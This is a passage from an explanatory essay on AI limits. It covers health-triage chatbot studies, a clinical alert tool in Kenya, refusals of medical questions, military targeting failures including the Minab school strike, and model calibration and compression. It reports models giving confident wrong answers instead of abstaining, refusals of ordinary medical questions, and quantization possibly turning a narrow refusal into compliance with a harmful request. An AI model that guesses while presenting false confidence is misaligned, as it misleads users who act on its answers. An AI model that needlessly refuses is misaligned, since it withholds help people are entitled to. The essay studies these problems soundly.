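Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt restricted ChatGPT Health to the information in the message and required it to answer with one of the four letters, even if it would normally ask a question. This made the responses easy to compare, but people don't use health chatbots this way.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two studies to see how much such restrictions matter. They tested other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region.

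The first study used 17 new scenarios. In an asthma case, the researchers changed only the answer format and ran each version 25 times. When the models had to pick a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care, GPT-5.2 chose it four times and Gemini 3 Flash six times. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

Forced letters seemed to be hiding skill that the models had. The second study, a faithful replication using the original 60 vignettes and six models, pointed the other way:

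| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original restrictions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The emergency column again covers only the four asthma and DKA vignettes. ChatGPT Health made one error in four on the same unvaried versions of these, so the fair comparison with the 17% is 25%, not 52%, although the sample is tiny.

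Scoring may explain much of the reversal. When the DKA patient reported only symptoms, the models typically replied in free text that this looked like DKA. They told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Two other language models then scored each reply as a letter. Their instructions were to score the main recommendation and not the contingencies, so they often gave this advice a C. When the same message asked for a single letter, the models being tested chose D every time.

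Every free-text answer that didn't get a D got a C, which on the original scale means the patient can wait a day or two. But someone who followed the free-text advice would go to hospital at once if their readings were high or if they couldn't take them. A doctor who reviewed two of the C answers thought the advice was appropriate and safe.

For the asthma patient who reported only symptoms, most answers fell short of D in every format, but the reviewing doctor doubted that D was the only defensible answer. Some of the measured error may therefore be disagreement between doctors.

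*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of three small open models as they processed a case. From that activity, the researchers could tell whether the case was an emergency about equally well with and without a requirement to answer with a letter. Yet the requirement made one model less accurate and the other two more accurate, although one of those gains could easily be chance. The restriction seems to take effect when the model selects its answer, after it has processed the case.

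Requiring the model to answer with a letter can hide good advice in one case and draw out a clear decision in another. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn their earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring, because each format produced new answers. Their results show that the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in ordinary use, but they do not show that the system is safe.

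It is still unknown how much a ban on questions worsens triage. In free text, 37% of answers asked the patient something and 60% gave advice that was conditional on information the model did not have, but no patient replied. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment in this field.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Letting the assistant ask questions helps only if it asks good ones and the patient answers them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to decide what care they needed and which conditions might be responsible. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

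When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so in only 66% to 73% of cases. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants who used the models named a relevant condition in their own answers, a lower rate than in the control group. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, while participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

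The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

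No rule stopped these models from asking for more information. They date from 2024, and newer ones may interview patients better, but the CARE-Bench results suggest the weakness persists. Bean and colleagues also ran the test with simulated patients, who did better than the human participants. A developer who tests only on simulations could therefore miss the problem.

A narrower tool may help people more than a general one. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which people who used the symptom checker Ada raised their accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT made no difference. This could be because Ada leads users through a series of questions. But the clearest improvement was in recognising cases that people could treat themselves, and neither tool significantly improved accuracy for emergencies.

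### Advising clinicians in Kenya

An assistant can instead advise a clinician, who can examine the patient and ask the questions. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o. It checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice or red for a serious problem. Clinicians must read a red alert before continuing, but they make every decision themselves.

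*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the AI tool made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one clinician credited the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

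Penda also limited when the tool could raise a red alert. In early tests, it raised too many about gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were often reasonable to ask for, but acting on every alert would have changed the clinicians' work too much, and clinicians start to ignore a tool that interrupts them constantly. Penda therefore loosened the criteria for incomplete histories and kept the red alerts for missing vital signs.

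A later randomised trial at Penda measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, so it may have had a small benefit that the trial could not detect. The trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, so it provides little evidence about emergencies.

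An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged about 92% of the advice safe and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified 72% of the time.

Leaving the decision to clinicians guards against the 4.2%, but much of the good advice goes unused. The clinicians may have had reasons the panel could not see, since they had the patient in front of them. Agweyu and colleagues did not test letting the AI make the decisions, so the trial cannot show whether this limit helped patients overall.

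### When an assistant refuses

Outright refusals of ordinary medical questions are now rare. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused 0.44% of benchmark questions across nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's rate was higher in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2%). People in distress may get more refusals than this, because they ask about riskier subjects.

Some of the answers assistants give are bad enough to justify limits. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 400 real conversations from four countries in the Global South and rated 128 of them as high-risk. Of those, 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice, and 56 lacked a needed referral to a professional. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested three models on questions about eating disorders and found that none consistently refused in risky situations. Sometimes a model began with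 a warning and then gave unsafe dietary advice.

The evidence that refusals harm people is thin. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian et al., 2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Only 13 of the users had ever encountered a refusal. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated a set of example refusals at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07, both close to the midpoint. Most of the examples came from people who had complained online, which probably lowered the ratings.

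In interviews, some users described refusals as a betrayal or as losing a friend. One, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry at the time but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. Another user avoided crisis lines because she feared for her privacy and worried that the police might turn up.

There is even less evidence on where people go after a refusal, and none of these studies tracked it. Most of Bean and colleagues' control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site, but nobody had refused to help them first. The quality of these alternatives varies. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* found that symptom checkers gave appropriate advice in 71% of emergencies. In the small comparison *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient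 Self-Triage*, the NHS's online checker sent four of five emergencies straight to hospital and told the fifth patient to speak to a nurse. ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five to hospital, but both over-triaged a kidney infection.

Suppose an assistant refuses to advise 100 people who have an emergency. If 60 of them turn to a symptom checker that is right 71% of the time and the other 40 do nothing, about 43 will get the right advice. The refusal is harmful if the assistant would have advised more than 43 of them correctly. If the refusal instead connects all 100 to a nurse who is right 95% of the time, it helps if the assistant would have advised fewer than 95 correctly. Nobody has measured how many people do each of these things after a refusal, so a company that adds a refusal rule is guessing at its effect.

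Users in Tang and colleagues' study wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before refusing. When one man was chatting about how alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the assistant replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor.

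## Weapons targeting with poor discrimination or outdated information

Armed forces can check a target again before they attack, just as a triage assistant can refer a patient for a missing test, but they cannot undo a strike. Attacking the right target involves several separate tasks, and a force may do some extremely well and others badly.

### The steps of targeting

| Step | Question | Example of a failure |
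|---|---|---|
| Finding | Is something there? | A radar misses a low-flying drone |
| Identifying | What is it? | An analyst takes a school for a barracks |
| Checking | Is that still true, and who else is nearby? | Nobody compares an old satellite photo with a new one |
| Deciding | Should we attack? | A commander accepts too much danger to civilians for a minor target |
| Striking | Does the weapon hit its aim point? | A bomb lands in the next street |

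Suppose analysts identify 1,000 buildings as military and are wrong about 50 of them. If checkers catch 40 of these errors, ten civilian buildings stay on the target list, and accurate missiles will destroy all ten. Better aim protects people near a real military target, but it doesn't protect people inside a misidentified building.

The US military plans strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the software condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The data date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor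 guide to how well Maven works now.

### Landmines

An anti-personnel landmine cannot identify its target or decide whether to strike. It explodes under a few kilograms of pressure, so a child can set it off as easily as a soldier can. *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey by anti-mine campaigners, counted 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 2023. Civilians made up 84% of the victims whose civilian or military status was known.

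A landmine is dangerous because it can kill people without distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Some limits reduce the harm without giving it that ability. An anti-vehicle mine usually takes more than 100 kg of pressure to set off, so people on foot normally don't trigger it, but a civilian bus can. A timer, if it works, can disarm a mine before farmers return to their fields. Most countries have gone further and banned anti-personnel mines.

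### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, is much more capable than a landmine. Its radar tracks flying objects, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border fired at a British Tornado returning from a mission. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules covered many such missiles from around the world, and the board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The battery also sent the Tornado an electronic request to identify itself but got no reply, probably because the jet's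 equipment had failed.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing, but waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

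On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile. In a 2005 review of the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that the batteries had faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties. If each of the about 60 batteries had detected every flight, they would have had almost 2.5 million chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes.

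The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly and that air-defence systems were not sharing enough information. Those findings matter at least as much as the recommendation, because the crew that shot down the Tornado could already hold fire, but nearly everything they knew about the jet came from the system that had misclassified it.

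### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab, according to an investigation cited in AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. There is no final count of the dead. The local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175.

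US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An American analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but no one updated the record. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

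The information was public. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers would have had to compare new pictures with old ones to notice these changes.

Albergotti describes the usual checks on targets that planners choose in advance. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and human reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images. An optional procedure also tests the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested either check for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the optional procedure on the first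 day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring compound explained the damage. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The US government rejects the report. If the mission is right about the aim point, the weapon hit where it was aimed, and the failure was in identifying and checking the target.

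The Pentagon had also cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, has reduced its civilian protection team from ten people to one. Whether the larger team would have caught the error is unknown, but someone would have had the job of looking for it.

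The Pentagon's investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had not ordered a standard intelligence review. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, when *Newsweek* published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility.

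### The role of AI in Minab

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US officials have confirmed the military used Maven to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had a role in the school strike, and most reporting on that question relies on anonymous sources.

Albergotti's sources blame people. They think the compound was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. They say Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that is true, nobody has publicly shown that Claude or Maven suggested the school.

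O'Connor cites other reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. These accounts may be compatible. Analysts could have made the error years earlier, and software could have turned their list into strike plans so quickly that nobody looked properly at the school again.

The US military has made similar errors without such software. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier strikes in Afghanistan. The first, in 2015, hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people. The second, in 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Leaving AI out of targeting would therefore not prevent this kind of mistake.

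### Whether better discrimination would spare civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he points out that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until its target is confirmed. It doesn't feel fear or anger, and it may have better sensors and combine information faster than a person can. If he is right, a permanent ban on autonomous weapons would lead to more civilian deaths. Arkin has supported a moratorium until these machines can outperform soldiers, and he does not claim that any already do.

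The Minab strike gives some support to a more modest version of this argument, in which AI checks targets and people still decide. An internet search could have found the school, and software can run thousands of searches without fatigue. Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. According to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the software can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. There are no public figures on how many errors this catches.

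Critics reply that militaries mostly use AI to produce more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each one. The US and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that many civilian deaths come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing methods could repeat these errors faster. But Lewis does not oppose military AI, and he wants forces to start asking for tools that protect civilians.

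The best-known evidence for the critics' view comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was often whether the person was male. The army reportedly knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, it included about 3,700 people by mistake.

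The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the 10% figure. If the accounts are accurate, a better classifier would have fixed only part of the problem, because the officers also said that commanders had decided to allow 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

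Arkin and his critics can each be right about part of the problem, because civilian deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the error rate. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes and 4% hit the wrong target. A better system cuts the error rate to 1% but also finds enough targets for 1,000 strikes, so the number of wrong strikes rises from four to ten. If the force would have carried out 1,000 strikes anyway, the better system cuts the number from 40 to ten. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI replaces strikes that would have happened anyway or adds new ones. The speed of the Iran campaign suggests that it adds at least some, but nobody knows how many strikes there would have been without Maven.

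### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Two days before the Minab strike, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. He wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he said such weapons might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to help with research to make the systems more reliable, but Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted.

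The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, already calls for human judgement over the use of force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he would label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

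Amodei argues mainly that the models are not reliable enough for use in weapons, an objection that could eventually be resolved by better models. The Pentagon mostly addressed who should decide, and did not try to show that the models were reliable enough. Both positions are reasonable up to a point. A supplier knows its product's weaknesses and can refuse to sell it for a use it considers unsafe, while an elected government has a better claim than a company to set military policy.

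Anthropic's limit would prevent a model from choosing and attacking a target with no person involved. It would probably not have saved the school in Minab, because officials say human commanders decide on strikes. Their approval did little to protect the school if the record they used was wrong and nobody had checked it.

### Matching limits to failures

Limiting speed helps when the people checking targets lack time. If officers have 20 seconds for each name on a list, capping the number of names they approve in a day gives them a chance to read the evidence. The same cap might have done little in Minab, where the record had been wrong for years and staff had already reviewed the building several times. More time helps only if people use it to look for new information. A mandatory delay could be fatal for a Patriot crew with a missile coming towards them.

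Restricting a weapon to certain types of target is useful when it cannot tell people apart. A system that may fire automatically only at ballistic missiles is much less dangerous to civilians than one that may fire at people. But the restriction depends on the system recognising the permitted type, and in 2003 a Patriot system misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. Narrower classification rules might have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot shot down the same year, though rules that are too narrow would let real missiles through.

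Requiring fresh confirmation before a strike is the limit that best fits Minab. If confirming a fixed target takes an analyst half an hour, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or about 63 analysts working one eight-hour shift. That is a lot of work for the first day of a war, but analysts could do much of it in the weeks before, then quickly check for changes before the strike. The rule would be harder to apply to a mobile missile launcher, which may leave while the analyst is checking.

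*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (*Foreign Policy in Focus*, 2026) proposes a different limit, which would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after any strike that causes grave harm to civilians. These steps could not have saved the first school, but they might save another building with the same kind of faulty record. Nine months after Minab, the public still has no official account of which checks failed.

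Some existing limits on Maven may also need loosening. Maven cannot correct outdated information in the official databases or remove a target by itself. This is sensible because a false correction could mark a civilian building as military. But the military could let the software suspend a target until a person reviews it, while still forbidding it to add one, since a mistaken addition could kill people and a mistaken suspension would usually only cause a delay. An enemy might exploit the rule by creating a fake website for a school inside a real base, so reviewers would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as recent satellite pictures of children in the yard.

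## Smaller and filtered language models

The database that listed the school in Minab as a military site did not indicate how likely that entry was to be wrong. A language model can in principle report its confidence or decline to answer. A weak model that does this reliably may be safer than a strong one that doesn't, provided people can take the questions it declines to a better source. A developer choosing a smaller model therefore needs to test how reliably it flags its likely errors, as well as how many questions it answers correctly.

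### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions:

| Confidence | Small model: answers | Small model: right | Large model: answers | Large model: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 20 | 12 |
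| 90% | 10 | 9 | 70 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 72 |

The small model is perfectly calibrated. The large model gets more answers right, but its accuracy is ten percentage points below its confidence at every level. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers at each level, is zero for the small model and ten points for the large one. Someone who acts only on answers with 90% confidence gets ten answers from the small model, one of them wrong, and 70 from the large model, 14 of them wrong.

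A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to pick out its own mistakes. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to distrust. Another model with the same accuracy might report 90% confidence on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and be right at those rates. A user who needs at least 75% confidence could use none of the first model's answers but half of the second's, of which one in ten would be wrong.

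### When answering pays

Abstention means declining to answer or act when confidence is too low. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that would reward it. Each test question would come with a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

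expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is greater than zero, which means

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

p − pt > t − pt

p > t

The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 points for 90%. With a target of zero, a wrong answer loses no points, so even a wild guess is worth making. The threshold for sending a patient to hospital comes from the same kind of comparison between two errors.

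The rule can reverse the ranking of the two models in the table. With a target of 85%, a wrong answer loses about 5.7 points, and both models answer only when they are 90% confident. The small model scores 9 − 5.7, or about 3 points. The large model scores 56 − (14 × 5.7), or about −23. Under ordinary scoring, where errors carry no penalty and both models answer every question, the large model scores 72 and the small model scores 60.

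Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. They argue that training rewards guessing because developers optimise models to do well on such tests. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

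Ideally, the penalty would match the harm an error does in real use, but that harm varies too much between users and tasks for one test to capture. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the target included in the test instructions. Testers could then vary it and check whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty for errors rises. The scheme still treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad, and it has no separate score for a useful clarifying question or a partly hedged answer.

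### How a small model can know its limits

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, argues that even a small model can judge its own knowledge, because being calibrated can take much less computation than being accurate. For example, when asked a question in Māori, a small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust its understanding.

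Kalai and colleagues also give the extreme mathematical example of a model that has no knowledge of a language and gives every possible text the same probability. The model would be useless, but it satisfies their measure of calibration. Although that measure is weak, because it checks only one probability threshold, the example shows that calibration requires no knowledge of the subject. A program that picks answers at random on a four-option quiz and always reports 25% confidence is also calibrated.

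Most small models in use have a lot of partial knowledge, which is harder for them to handle than complete ignorance. A model with a little medical knowledge, for example, has to distinguish the drug interactions it has learned from those that only sound familiar. Shrinking a model may therefore leave it with many half-known facts, and the developer cannot assume that the model will recognise which facts it only half knows.

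The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, tends to produce good calibration. This stage penalises the model for putting too much or too little probability on what comes next, so a systematically overconfident model can improve its score by becoming less confident. But the same stage also produces errors, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model at this stage to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

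Later training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, can reduce these errors but often worsens calibration. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already noted this trade-off. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards.

Developers may be able to recover some of what is lost. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that the confidence they stated in words was often better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Asking for several possible answers first improved calibration further. Using this method with a standard statistical correction often cut the expected calibration error by more than half. Those models are long out of date, but the result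 suggests that later training had obscured, but not destroyed, their information about their own limits.

### How often current models guess

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and that calibration improved with size. In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger models with more training as assistants avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible-looking wrong answers. These findings are compatible because the probability a model assigns to an answer is separate from whether it gives that answer, so it can still give its best guess when it assigns that guess a low probability.

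Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures the second kind of behaviour with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It defines a "hallucination rate", which amounts to a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The figures from late 2026 vary enormously:

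| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and are for the models' maximum effort setting. The figure for Fable 5.2 is calculated from two published scores. The model answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 67, so it got about 12% wrong. That is 57% of the 21% it did not get right.

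General ability does not explain the differences. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 on the firm's overall index at its top setting, between the two OpenAI models, yet it guesses far less often than either. Size does not explain them either. LFM3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a tiny fraction of what leading models are thought to have. In an earlier version of *AA-Omniscience*, a model with a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

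A low guessing rate can come from caution alone, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. Suppose a tiny model knows 5% of the answers and guesses on 8% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, it gives five right answers and about eight wrong ones, while Fable 5.2 gives 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The tiny model makes fewer errors, but about 60% of its answers are wrong, compared with about 13% of Fable's, so someone who trusts every answer they get is much better off with Fable.

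Changes over time also suggest that developers have considerable control over guessing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% to 51%, while accuracy had risen only modestly. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Google's newest models are at 4%. These comparisons are rough because Artificial Analysis has since removed the easiest questions from the test, but that is unlikely to explain Google's fall of 84 percentage points.

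Scoring has begun to change too. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the overall index and avoiding guesses another 5%. Under these weights, if a model gets half the questions right and guesses wrong on half of the rest, attempting one more question raises its expected score only if it is more than about 67% likely to be right. This rewards abstaining when unsure, but most of the index consists of other tests.

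### Distillation and quantization

Developers often make a cheaper model by distillation, training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). This can teach the student to sound as certain as the teacher without giving it the same knowledge. Suppose the teacher knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and declines the other 20, and the student is large enough to retain only 50 of those answers. If the student trains on all the teacher's responses, it learns to answer 80 questions with confidence, including 30 whose answers it cannot retain. Copying the teacher's refusals doesn't solve this, because the teacher declines only the questions it can't answer itself.

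Experiments on fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) make this risk plausible. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, which found that simple fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it. In response, a developer could check which questions the student can answer and replace the teacher's answers to the others with "I don't know".

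Small models can be cautious if developers train them to be. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that OpenAI designed one of its smaller models, GPT-5 mini-thinking, to admit uncertainty much more often than the earlier o4-mini.

Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights, another name for its parameters, less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Rounding every weight slightly shifts the scores from which the model chooses its next words. Suppose a model can either give an answer or decline, and the difference between the two scores determines the probabilities:

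| Question | Score gap before rounding | Chance of answering | Score gap after rounding | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 3.0 in favour of answering | 95% | 2.8 in favour of answering | 94% |
| Borderline | 0.1 in favour of declining | 48% | 0.1 in favour of answering | 52% |

The rounding shifts the first score gap by 0.2 towards declining and the second by 0.2 towards answering. If the model always takes the likelier option, its behaviour changes only on the borderline question. An accuracy test made up mostly of well-known facts could miss this change. Rounding could also make the model comply with a harmful request that the original only narrowly refused, and the accuracy test could miss that too. Rounding can push a borderline case either way, and this arithmetic does not show how often it changes the model's behaviour. A company that compresses a model should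 therefore repeat the calibration and refusal tests on the compressed version, even if its accuracy has barely changed.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can try to remove only the knowledge that would help someone do serious harm, instead of shrinking the whole model. They can either filter that knowledge out of the training data or suppress it in a finished model using methods researchers call unlearning.

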